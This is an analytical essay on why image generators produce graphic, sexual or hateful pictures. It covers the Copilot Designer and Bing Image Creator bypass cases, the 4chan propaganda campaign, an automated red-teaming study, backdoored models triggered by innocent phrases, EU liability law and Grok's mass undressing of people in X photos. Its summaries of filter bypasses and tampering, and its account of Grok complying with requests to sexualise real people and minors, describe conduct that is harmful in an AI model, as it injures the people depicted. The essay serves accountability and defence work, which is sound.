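The missing-photo joke shows that a system may make a picture even when the input it is supposed to work on is missing. It is unclear why the invented pictures were so often eerie. One guess is that people usually ask for restoration when a photograph is old, torn and stained. A generator with little other information may therefore draw damage, which looks like an injury when it is on a face.

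The developer can check whether the missing input is responsible by running the same instruction with an ordinary photo, a blank file and no file. If it is, only the runs without a usable photo should produce graphic images. Testing the guess about damage would also require comparing different editing instructions, all without a photo.

The best fix is to stop before generating anything. Software can check whether an upload is missing or blank, and the chat model can then ask for the file. Vague text is harder to handle, because users would tire of a product that asked a question about every short prompt. A developer might instead choose bland defaults for details the user leaves open, and have the model ask only when a request makes no sense without more information.

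### Edits that change more than the user asked

A generator that redraws an entire uploaded photo may alter parts the user never mentioned. For example, a nurse might ask for better lighting in a ward photo and get back an image in which the dressing on a patient's arm has become an open wound. Another user might ask for a new background behind a friend and get back an image of the friend wearing less clothing. The second result is worse because it can harm a real person, even though nobody wanted it.

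This too is only a conjectured cause of graphic images. An investigator can check it by laying the edited picture over the original and looking for changes outside the area the user named. The appropriate fix is to confine the edit to that area and copy the rest of the photo unchanged. When an edit affects the whole picture, as a lighting change does, the system can compare the two versions and reject the edited one if it adds injuries or removes clothing.

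### Copilot Designer, December 2023 to March 2024

The best-documented public case of harmless prompts producing graphic images involves Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who did not work on the product, tested it in his own time and described what he found in letters published together as *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024).

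When a Microsoft employee typed only "car accident" into Microsoft Copilot's image generator, it produced a picture of a woman kneeling in front of a car in her underwear, and several of women in lingerie sitting on a car or walking in front of one. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Copilot Generates Demons When Prompted for Abortion Rights Images, Employee Says*, the prompt "pro choice" produced images of demons about to eat an infant and of a smiling woman bleeding heavily. The employee collected more than 200 troubling images.

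Jones also complained that a prompt about teenagers playing a game of assassins with assault rifles produced endless photorealistic pictures of children with guns. That prompt named both the teenagers and the rifles, so the images were roughly what the user had requested, and in this case Jones was objecting to Microsoft allowing them.

#### Whom Jones told

Jones's first report, on 1 December 2023, was about a different problem, a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards. Microsoft's internal security system replied the same day. The reply, which GeekWire published, said the report didn't seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, suggested he contact OpenAI, and closed the case. Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. He took it down after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal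 department demanded its removal.

On 30 January 2024 he wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the attorney general of Washington State, and he later met Senate committee staff. In an internal post on 14 February, which drew over 70,000 views, he described the "car accident" pictures and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product temporarily. He had also sent images to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. He wrote that its reporting address went to five employees and gave him no tracking number, and that a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him the office didn't forward reports to the product team.

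On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. By then he had already suggested adding warnings to the product and raising the Android app's age rating from "everyone" to 17 and over. CNN reported that he urged Microsoft to follow Google, which had just paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after complaints that they were historically inaccurate.

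#### What Microsoft answered

In January, Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated Jones's technique and found that it did not get past their safety filters. Even if that is right, the finding applies only to the reported bypass. It doesn't show what someone will see after typing "car accident" without trying to bypass anything.

In a more general statement in March, Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and said it had recommended its internal reporting channels (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). The FTC confirmed only that it had received his letter.

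According to Gizmodo, CNBC independently produced pictures similar to Jones's, but Gizmodo's own attempts failed. An occasional fault would be easy to miss in a handful of attempts. Jones didn't publish how many pictures he had generated to find his 200 examples, so the real rate is unknown.

#### Which words Microsoft blocked

The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that by 8 March Copilot Designer was refusing "pro choice", "pro life", "four twenty" (a time of day and slang for cannabis) and the prompt about teenagers with rifles, but still produced violent car-crash scenes. A new message warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

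Most of these prompts were not misuse, although Neowin quotes Microsoft as saying that it was strengthening its filters to "mitigate misuse of the system". A student making a poster about the abortion debate is not misusing the generator, and showing the student a warning about violations blames them for graphic content that the generator added.

Blocking a phrase stops the request before it reaches the generator but doesn't change the generator. The generator still associates abortion rights with the same images, so other words with the same meaning can produce them. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*, Microsoft's list of blocked phrases included the misspelling "pro choce", presumably because it could still produce the pictures.

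Block lists also fail for common subjects. Microsoft could refuse "four twenty" without upsetting many people, but a general image tool that refused every request for a car accident would be useless to driving instructors and insurers. Blocking a phrase is a sensible emergency measure because it takes effect at once. The developer should then measure the fault in the generator, including with related wordings, and remove the block once the fault is fixed.

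Jones's account suggested that a product's own safeguards were a better place for such a repair. He told O'Brien that the core problem lay in DALL·E 3, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the faults he saw in Copilot Designer. If he was right, the same generator could be much safer in one product than in another, and a company that builds on someone else's model has to test its own version.

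### How often harmless prompts go wrong

A few months after Jones's letters, *ART* (2024), short for automatic red-teaming, used software to search systematically for harmless prompts that lead to unsafe pictures.

One language model writes a prompt, and an image generator makes a picture from it. A second model, which can interpret pictures, suggests how to bring the result closer to a harmful theme such as violence or self-harm. The first model revises the prompt, and the cycle runs 50 times. Four text detectors then discard any prompt that looks unsafe. The generator makes five pictures from each remaining prompt, and six image detectors check them. The prompt counts as a success if at least one picture is flagged.

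The researchers ran this search on three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators, with the safety filters off. It succeeded with 56% of its prompts on version 1.5, 58% on version 2.1 and 63% on the larger XL. Version 2.1 still produced sexual pictures although its makers had filtered such images out of the training data. The success rate for FLUX.1-dev, a newer open model, was 64%, calculated from the study's counts. For the commercial products DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, the study gives examples, some bloody or violent, but no success rates.

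These figures show that harmless wording does little to prevent harmful images when the prompt is being steered towards harm. They do not mean that half of all innocent requests produce such images. Some of the prompts also described harmless things that look like gore, and OpenAI would treat such descriptions as a sign of intent.

For comparison, *ART* ran ordinary photo captions through Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of 248 captions, 16 (6.45%) produced at least one flagged picture. The detector counts imply that between 16 and 24 of the 1,240 pictures were flagged, or 1.3% to 1.9%, which is close to Friedrich and colleagues' figure of about 1% for harmless prompts. Both figures probably overstate the danger because detectors raise false alarms, and *ART* attributes its own result mainly to the detectors' sensitivity.

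Research on more recent models has mostly used prompts meant to produce unsafe images, so it mostly doesn't measure how often harmless requests produce them. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year, but nine-tenths of their prompts were meant to provoke such images. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a test of five open models using news captions rewritten as deliberately unsafe prompts. People rated 1,500 of the resulting images and judged 89.2% of those from gore prompts harmful.

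None of these studies measures ordinary traffic on a current product, though developers could. In 2023 OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from a trial of DALL·E 3 and published how many of the pictures showed public figures. A similar count of unrequested gore or nudity would need a large random sample of requests, software to find the likely cases, and people to judge whether the user had asked for the content. If one ordinary request in 100,000 produces such an image, a million requests would contain only about ten examples.

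### Tampered models

Harmless prompts can also produce harmful pictures when someone has deliberately altered the model. Many companies build on a generator downloaded from a public site or pay an outside firm to do the training. Either source could supply a model that behaves normally except when a user types a particular innocent phrase, which triggers a harmful picture.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in the laboratory with their cat photos. They were interested in hateful cartoons because ordinary safety checks often miss them. One classifier was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but only 44% accurate on hateful memes. A developer may therefore first learn of the problem from the people the images target.

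The tampering also caused requests for similar subjects to produce the cartoon, and it made the model's pictures worse in general. In a tampered model, a replay test may therefore repeatedly produce nearly the same unwanted image for one narrow phrase, with a weaker effect on related phrases. An ordinary learned association would more likely produce varied unwanted images, and only in some runs.

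But Wu and colleagues also found a way to reduce the spread to other prompts, so a model can pass this test and still have been tampered with. A stronger check is to compare the model file with the original publisher's copy and run the suspect prompt on both. If only the company's copy produces the image, the model was changed after publication. The change may be innocent, because further training can make a model less safe by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on a small set of entirely safe pictures, its rate of unsafe images rose by 8.7 percentage points. The company's training records should show whether the altered behaviour came from its own training or was already in the file it received. If it was already there, the company should withdraw the model and replace it with a verified copy, since a filter for the one phrase users have reported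 would not block any other phrases that trigger such images.

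## When is the developer answerable for an image someone worked to obtain?

When an innocent prompt produces gore, few people would blame the user. Deliberate elicitation is harder to judge, because the user wanted the image and worked to get it. A developer is answerable for such an image if its product is partly at fault and the user's misconduct doesn't fully explain what happened. Two uses of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, a free generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, made this a public dispute in late 2023.

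### A rejected report

Josh McDuffie, a Canadian who calls himself an artist critical of society's standards, belonged to an online group that made AI pictures, some in very bad taste. In October 2023 he asked Image Creator for scenes of extreme violence, including mass shootings and beheadings. According to Geoffrey Fowler's Washington Post column *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023), McDuffie experimented until he found a wording that worked. Versions aimed at women and ethnic minorities and versions with politicians and celebrities also worked, and at that point he decided he had gone too far.

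Three days earlier, Microsoft had launched a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Microsoft listed Bing Image Creator among the eligible products and offered up to $15,000. McDuffie sent in his prompt, and two days later Microsoft replied that it did not meet the requirements for a security vulnerability. He reworded his description of the problem and was rejected again. Fowler then submitted the prompt himself, and Microsoft rejected that submission too. He also filled in Bing's form for reporting problematic images, waited a week and heard nothing.

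Microsoft responded after Fowler approached it as a journalist. A spokesman wrote that "some are trying to use it in ways that were not intended". On 27 November the company conceded it could have done more. On 5 December it said the prompt had used very specific language to bypass its system, and that it had improved its safeguards. The exact prompt stopped working, but after McDuffie changed a few words, the tool still produced images of people with injured necks and faces, with less blood.

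The rejections were defensible by definition, because security teams mostly deal with flaws that let someone steal data or take over a computer, and a gory picture does neither. But the other route Fowler tried also failed, so treating the reports as another team's responsibility meant that no one acted on them. Shane Jones had much the same experience that December, when Microsoft's internal security system closed his report about DALL·E 3.

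### Hateful images in bulk

While McDuffie was reporting his method, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, were spreading theirs in a coordinated propaganda campaign, which 404 Media described in *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*. A thread told users to make, edit and share images, and a linked guide suggested adding captions and posting the results on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. The guide's first image seemed to rely on a method that 404 Media had reported the day before, when people were using it for jokes that put cartoon characters into scenes of the September 11 attacks.

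Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) cites 254 posts from the first days of October that gave Image Creator's address on 4chan's far-right section. Some posts discussed how to get past the filters. The campaign was still running in November, when Media Matters, a US group that monitors right-wing media, found hundreds of shared links to the tool, with over 100,000 replies in total. Many replies included what looked like an AI image. Neither figure is a count of harmful images, so the size of the campaign's output is unknown.

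Microsoft gave Bellingcat the same sentence about unintended uses that it later gave Fowler, though the first case involved racists sharing their methods and the second a man who had reported his own. In both cases, Microsoft pointed to its users. OpenAI, which made DALL·E 3, pointed to Microsoft as the company offering the product, telling Bellingcat that Microsoft put its own safeguards on the model.

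### Blaming the user

Microsoft's answer has serious arguments in its favor. Anyone who designs a request to get past a safeguard knows that the picture is forbidden. Microsoft's content policy told users not to try to create material that could threaten or harm others, and these users tried anyway. A generator accepts almost any sentence, so no developer can test every request in advance. A filter strict enough to stop every bypass would also refuse legitimate requests from surgeons, historians and crime novelists. People also rarely blame toolmakers for what others do with their tools. The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads* compares the generator to Photoshop, whose maker, Adobe, does not control the pictures people edit with it.

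The Photoshop comparison is flawed because a generator does more of the work. Someone who fakes a politician's wounds in Photoshop has to find or paint them, and the result depends on that person's skill. A generator supplies the wounds, the lighting and the likeness, and does the same for the next person who asks. McDuffie himself gave ease and volume as the reasons to treat AI differently. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, similarly said of the 4chan campaign that people could now mass-produce variants of an image and overwhelm moderators.

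Users are still at fault when a tool makes a harmful image easy to produce, but that doesn't show that the developer is blameless. A defender of Microsoft could point to photocopiers, which made threatening leaflets easy to produce without shifting blame from the person who wrote the threat. But if a drunk driver crashes a car whose maker knew that the brakes were failing, both have done something wrong. The people in McDuffie's pictures also never accepted Microsoft's terms, so those terms can't settle what Microsoft owes them.

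### Calling it a defect

The opposing view is that safeguards are part of the product, and that they don't work if anyone can easily and repeatedly defeat them. Microsoft said on its website that Image Creator had controls to prevent harmful images, and it had put the tool into Windows Paint, where children might use it. Banning one user leaves the method available to everyone else, and only the company can change the filters. Fowler also found some evidence that better protection was possible. He tried the prompt on about half a dozen competitors, and all but one blocked it. OpenAI's own version of DALL·E 3 also blocked it.

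The comparison with competitors is weaker than it looks because McDuffie had shaped his wording by trial and error against Microsoft's filters. That gave other companies' filters an advantage, and wording shaped against theirs might have beaten them. Bellingcat's tests support this doubt, since none of the three rival generators it tested refused a prompt on a Nazi theme, although Bing drew explicit Nazi symbols more consistently. The result from OpenAI is harder to dismiss because it shows that Microsoft's own partner already had safeguards that could stop McDuffie's prompt on this model.

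The most serious objection to calling such cases defects is that almost any bypass is easy to use once someone has found it. If that made a product defective, every generator would be defective all the time, because someone will always find another wording, and the term would no longer distinguish careless companies from careful ones.

A company should be judged by what it knew, or should have found, at each date. Before anyone reports a bypass, that judgment should depend on whether competent testing would have caught it. After a report, the company knows about the bypass and can be expected to act. The worst part of Microsoft's record is therefore what followed the first report. Microsoft rejected reports of the prompt three times, and small variations of it still worked about two months later.

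### Ignoring effort for the gravest images

For CSAM and sexual images of real people, one argument for holding the developer answerable starts from the harm to the person depicted. A woman whose colleague makes a convincing fake nude of her is harmed just as badly whether he needed one attempt or five hundred. She gained nothing from the product, and she can't get the picture back once other people have copied it. The developer chose to release a system that could make it. On this view, the developer should answer for every such picture, much as the keeper of a tiger answers for an escape however good the cage was. A developer that finds this too risky can remove features, such as the editing of photographs of people.

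No developer can eliminate the risk while offering a useful generator. A model that can draw faces and bodies can also combine them to some extent, and a skilled person with a copy of the model can retrain it. The user's effort has to matter, because otherwise a company that had built excellent safeguards would be as much at fault as one that sold an app for undressing women.

Someone still has to bear the losses from the remaining failures, and a company that profits from the product is better placed to do so than the woman in the picture. That is a good reason for the company to compensate her and to fix the weakness at once, however hard it was to find. Whether the company is at fault depends instead on what it could reasonably have done.

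### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Lawmakers have drawn on all of these arguments, but they most often use the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines this as use of an AI system in a way that is "not in accordance with ..." but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the one the provider (roughly, the developer) gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

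Under this definition, a company can't defend itself by calling a use unintended, because all foreseeable misuse is unintended. The test is whether the company could have expected it. The Act came after the 2023 cases and did not govern them, but they show how the test works. Microsoft clearly expected requests for violent and hateful pictures, since it had written rules against them and built filters to enforce the rules. Nobody could have predicted McDuffie's exact sentence, but it was foreseeable that some users would reword a forbidden request until it worked. It is more useful to judge foreseeability by the kind of behaviour than by the exact wording, because a safeguard can't anticipate every sentence.

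The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse for leaving unclear whose intention sets the purpose and whether that intention has to be stated in advance. The Act's definition of intended purpose mostly answers both questions by referring to the provider's documents. The word "reasonably" is vaguer, so regulators and courts must decide how much ingenuity a provider should expect from its users.

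#### The EU's 2026 ban

People can still get current models to produce prohibited images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the widespread use of systems that generate CSAM and non-consensual intimate images as its reason for a new ban. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

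A product built to make such images is banned outright. Any other generator is banned only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must account for foreseeable ways to get around the safeguards and take reasonable steps to correct any circumvention it observes or others report.

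Even for CSAM, then, the EU takes effort into account when it decides whether a provider broke this rule. It judges the other party separately. A business that uses a generator in order to make such images breaks the ban, including when it gets past good safeguards to do so, while one that makes them by accident does not. (Private individuals fall outside this part of the Act, though other laws may apply to them.)

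The regulation sets no minimum rate for an outcome to count as "reproducible". Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. These guidelines may clarify the terms. The ban does not cover gore or hateful images, so it would not have applied to either of the 2023 cases.

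#### The parallel in product liability

Product liability law requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". Because the final text omits "and misuse", a defendant could argue that deliberately eliciting a harmful image isn't a reasonably foreseeable use. A claimant could answer that a predictable use is foreseeable whether or not the manufacturer approves of it.

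Several of the directive's rules bear directly on the attempt to blame the user:

- A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The woman in the fake nude could claim over a defect even though her colleague typed the request.
- A contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person, so a clause in the terms of use would not defeat her claim.
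- A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A user who worked for hours to get a gory picture, and was then distressed by it, would have a poor case.
- A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot escape liability for a defect that comes from a missing safety update. This matters to a developer that leaves a reported bypass open.
- A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This meets part of the objection about hindsight.

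The directive may still help few people who appear in such images. It covers death, personal injury and damage to property or data. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, so humiliation alone would not be enough. It is also unclear whether an image can support a claim at all. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the directive's reasoning that online software is a product and an AI provider is a manufacturer, but that information is not a product. A developer could argue that an image is only information, and a claimant could reply that the defect lies in the generator's safeguards. No court has ruled on this, because the directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

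### A graded test

Because a developer can't wait for a court to rule on each report, it can grade how easy the image was to obtain and compare that grade with the harm the image does. The grade is based on four factors, each worth up to two points.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Specialist knowledge | Practice with image generators | None |
| Attempts needed to find the method | More than 100 | 10 to 100 | Fewer than 10, or the method is already circulating |
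| Success rate of the finished request | Below 1% | 1% to 20% | Above 20% |
| Ease of sharing | Needs special software or a long exchange | Others must follow instructions | Others can simply paste it |

The worse the harm, the fewer points it takes to make the developer answerable. The threshold might be 6 out of 8 for a gory picture of an invented adult, 4 for a hateful picture or a violent one of a real person, and 2 for CSAM or intimate image abuse. These numbers are suggested starting points, which a developer should adjust after testing them on its own past cases. Harm sets the threshold instead of adding to the score because otherwise an easy route to something mild could count the same as a difficult route to something terrible.

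Attempts and success rate are separate measures. Someone might need 300 attempts to find a wording that then works half the time. Only the finder has to make those attempts, because everyone who receives the wording starts from the finished request. A circulating method therefore scores two points for attempts, however long it took to find.

Staff measure the success rate with a replay test. If the rate is *p*, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one image, which is 500 attempts at 0.2% and 2.5 at 40%. Staff must not run this test for suspected CSAM, but they can estimate the rate from the attempts already in the logs.

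#### Two invented reports

Suppose the moderator of a football forum reports that members are sharing a two-sentence prompt that produces realistic pictures of a rival club's manager with fatal wounds. The developer runs it 300 times and gets such a picture 120 times (40%). The prompt scores 8 because it takes no skill, is already circulating and can be pasted in as is. That is well above the threshold of 4 that applies because the manager is a real person, so the developer is answerable. The fans broke the rules too, but "users circumvented our safeguards" would be an inadequate reply to the manager.

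Suppose a security researcher reports a gory picture of an invented adult. She needed three weeks, 900 attempts and software she wrote for the purpose. Her finished method, a long exchange, works in 2 of 1,000 runs. It scores 0, below the threshold of 6, so the developer is not answerable for the image. The developer should still thank her, record the method and fix the weakness it exploits when practical.

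The second verdict would change if someone put the researcher's software on a public website with a simple button. Skill, attempts and sharing would each rise to two points, for a total of 6, and the developer would become answerable for the pictures that followed because it had known about the weakness and left it open. If her 900 attempts had instead produced a fake nude of a real person, the score would still be 0 and the developer would not be at fault, but it would need to repair the weakness immediately.

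McDuffie's prompt is harder to score because nobody published the number of attempts or the success rate. It was written in ordinary English, and Fowler could use it once he had the text. Those two facts add up to about three points before counting the other two factors. Pictures that seemed to have been made using similar weaknesses were also appearing on social media. The prompt would very probably have passed the threshold of 4 for violent pictures of real people.

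### Blame, repair and good faith

Whether to blame the user and whether to repair the product are separate decisions. Blame depends on what this user knew and wanted, while the need for repair depends on what the next user could do with the same method. A developer can therefore suspend an account and open a fault report over the same image. Microsoft's sentence about unintended uses may have fairly described the people using the tool, but it had no bearing on whether the filters needed fixing.

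Blame also depends on whether the person was testing the system in good faith or abusing it. Testers and abusers may make identical requests, so the evidence has to come from what the person did before and afterwards. A good-faith tester normally uses invented people, stops once the weakness is clear, keeps few images and reports the method to the developer before publishing anything. An abuser typically picks a target, keeps or circulates the images, or passes on the method so others can make more. Job titles are weak evidence, since a professional can abuse a system and an amateur can report a fault responsibly.

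The 4chan users clearly acted in bad faith, because they traded methods in order to spread racist pictures. Mindgard clearly acted in good faith when it told OpenAI about its altered prompt before publishing. McDuffie is harder to judge. He did not set out to test anything, and he made violent pictures of real politicians and of minorities when pictures of invented people would have exposed the same weakness. But he then stopped and reported himself twice. The prospect of $15,000 doesn't count against him, since Microsoft had offered it for this kind of work. Nor does taking the method to a journalist, because he had tried the company first and Fowler did not print the prompt. A fair reviewer could criticise the early pictures and still treat the report as one made in good faith.

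Timing helps expose false claims of research. A user who mentions research only after the developer suspends the account deserves much less trust than one who reported the method unprompted. Except where CSAM is involved, a developer also has a practical reason to be lenient with people who report what they find. If it bans them along with the abusers, it will lose their reports, while the abusers can open new accounts.

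## What if the harmful image comes from using the product as designed?

Some reported images come from users asking for something the product was built to do, with no bypass or accident involved. If a medical illustrator asks for a detailed picture of an open wound, the image is legitimate, and a developer that receives a complaint about it may have nothing to fix. But if a company offers a button for altering strangers' photographs, the feature itself can cause the harm.

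### When a graphic image is legitimate

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a published document, as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, models should not produce erotica or extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts where sensitive content is appropriate. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited in every context.

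Most of these exceptions are easy to apply to generated images. A wound-care manual has to show infected tissue, a history teacher may want a picture of a field hospital in 1916, and a horror director needs storyboards. The exception for news is harder to apply. A photograph of a massacre is valuable because it records what happened, which a generated image can't do. An editor might use a generated image as a labelled illustration, but a realistic image of a recent attack could mislead people even in a serious newspaper.

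Context should also decide how graphic the picture is. The wound-care manual needs accurate tissue but no screaming patient, while a horror poster may need a screaming person but very little anatomical detail. Evidence of the context comes from the conversation and the product. For example, if a medical publisher has built an app on the model, the app's standing instructions can establish the purpose before the user types anything.

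Anyone can claim that a picture is for a film, and the developer usually can't check. The more harm a false claim could do, the less the developer should rely on it. Someone who lies to get a gory picture of an invented adult gets roughly what they could have seen in a cinema, so the developer can take users at their word. If the picture shows the user's real neighbour with his throat cut, a false claim may help someone make a threat, so the developer needs better evidence. A nude picture of a real person requires that person's consent, whatever the user's purpose.

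OpenAI moved towards this kind of judgement in 2025. When it launched the image generator built into ChatGPT, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was shifting from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

Grok's rules set a different limit. Grok was developed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026 and has since renamed. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a post by Musk from 14 January 2026. He wrote that, with the adult-content setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, but not real ones, to the standard of an R-rated film. He added that the standard would vary with local law.

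A Grok user therefore needs only the right setting and an invented subject, not an artistic or scientific purpose. This is easier to enforce than OpenAI's rule because software can check a setting but can't verify a purpose. But Musk's post doesn't address gore, and his standard works only if the system can tell real people from imaginary ones. An uploaded photograph strongly suggests that the person is real, and Grok had been altering such photographs on a very large scale in the weeks before Musk's post.

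### One-click editing of other people's photos

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that could make adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website. On 15 August a coalition of fifteen groups called for an investigation of Grok Imagine, the company's tool for making pictures and video. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), the tool was then part of a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos.

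Late in 2025, xAI built the editing tools into X, so users could alter a picture from someone else's post and share the result there. They could also tag Grok's account in a reply and type the change they wanted. Requests to undress people increased throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a nonprofit that studies online platforms. Shortly before 29 December, Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click, and use of the feature rose sharply.

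Some of the targets had started by using Grok themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the original AI Forensics study, describes teenagers, most of them apparently girls, who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users, mostly male, then replied with their own requests. Under one girl's post, they used the same feature on the same photograph to degrade her. They asked for a Nazi uniform, a tiny bikini and an explicit sexual scene, and Grok complied every time.

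On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The account belongs to the chatbot, so the apology was a model's output and is little evidence of what xAI knew or intended to do. xAI first announced a restriction twelve days later.

### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online harm. The CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

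CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made on X in that period. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 across the full total. To count sexualised images of children, the researchers used AI to find candidates and then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101, which scales up to 23,338.

Dividing 3,002,712 images by the 15,840 minutes in eleven days gives about 190 per minute, which matches the rate CCDH states. Because the random sample is so large, the sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000. Sampling error matters more in the estimate for children, which is based on a count of only 101 and has a 95% interval of about 19,000 to 28,000.

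Labelling mistakes could shift the main estimate further. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool, which combines precision and recall. A tool with that score might catch every sexualised image but wrongly flag some others, or make no false flags but miss some sexualised images, so the true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million.

The definition is a bigger reason for caution. CCDH counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation; a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; or sexual fluids. An ordinary beach photo would qualify. The researchers did not look at the prompts or the original pictures, so they could not tell who had consented, which originals were already sexualised, or which images Grok had made from text alone. The study is good evidence that Grok was mass-producing sexualised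 pictures, but it does not support the claim that Grok undressed 3 million people against their will. It also leaves out images made on Grok's website and app.

A separate count gave a lower rate of the same order of magnitude. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined a day's output from Grok's account in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or about 112 a minute, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Her count may be lower because it covered a single day or because it used a narrower definition.

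#### The AI Forensics study

Bouchaud's study gives more detail on how people used the feature. On 2 January he collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account and 20,000 images that it had made, all from 25 December to 1 January. He did not filter either set by content. Google's Gemini model then classified each image by the apparent age and sex of anyone shown and by whether they wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini.

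People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed these proportions. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

Gemini classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or under, but that figure includes fully dressed children. Bouchaud reviewed those images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the whole collection. CCDH reported a share of 0.5% for sexualised children, more than three times as high. Its study covered mostly later days and a wider range of sexualised content, and neither Bouchaud nor CCDH could know anyone's real age.

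About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under someone else's post. These figures don't directly prove that users were altering strangers' pictures, because the original study found only that at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. The rest included ordinary questions, which people also often ask Grok under other people's posts. The later policy brief mistakenly treats all 50,000 posts as image requests. The examples and the common words in the image requests, such as "her", "remove" and "bikini", are better evidence of what people were doing to strangers' photos.

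Bouchaud's percentages describe 20,000 images from about 8,500 users. They shouldn't be scaled up to the whole of X because, unlike CCDH, he did not sample at random from a known total, and he says his conclusions apply only to the data he collected.

### What each restriction changed

On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, but the feature stayed the same.

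#### 9 January: paying subscribers only

X then limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The British government called this insulting to victims, and a spokesperson for the prime minister said X had merely turned a tool for making unlawful images into a paid feature (Fortune, 2026).

X's reason for the paywall, according to PBS, was that it could hold paying users accountable if they broke the law or its policies. A payment record does make people easier to trace. The paywall probably also reduced the number of images, since AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for their status, had made only 22% of the images before the change. If those users carried on as before, and the same share of their images was sexualised as of everyone's, CCDH's figure of 190 sexualised images a minute would fall to about 42. That is still about 60,000 a day,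 and the maker's subscription does not help the woman pictured.

#### 14 January: no revealing clothes

Five days later, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users including subscribers. X also said it would prevent people from generating such pictures "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW. This second restriction depends on the user's location, though the person pictured may live elsewhere.

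The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the editing block wasn't working yet. On X itself, though, AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing dropped from about half at the end of December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop must have come before the announcement took effect. X may have changed its filters without saying so, or the paywall may have driven away the users who made most of these requests.

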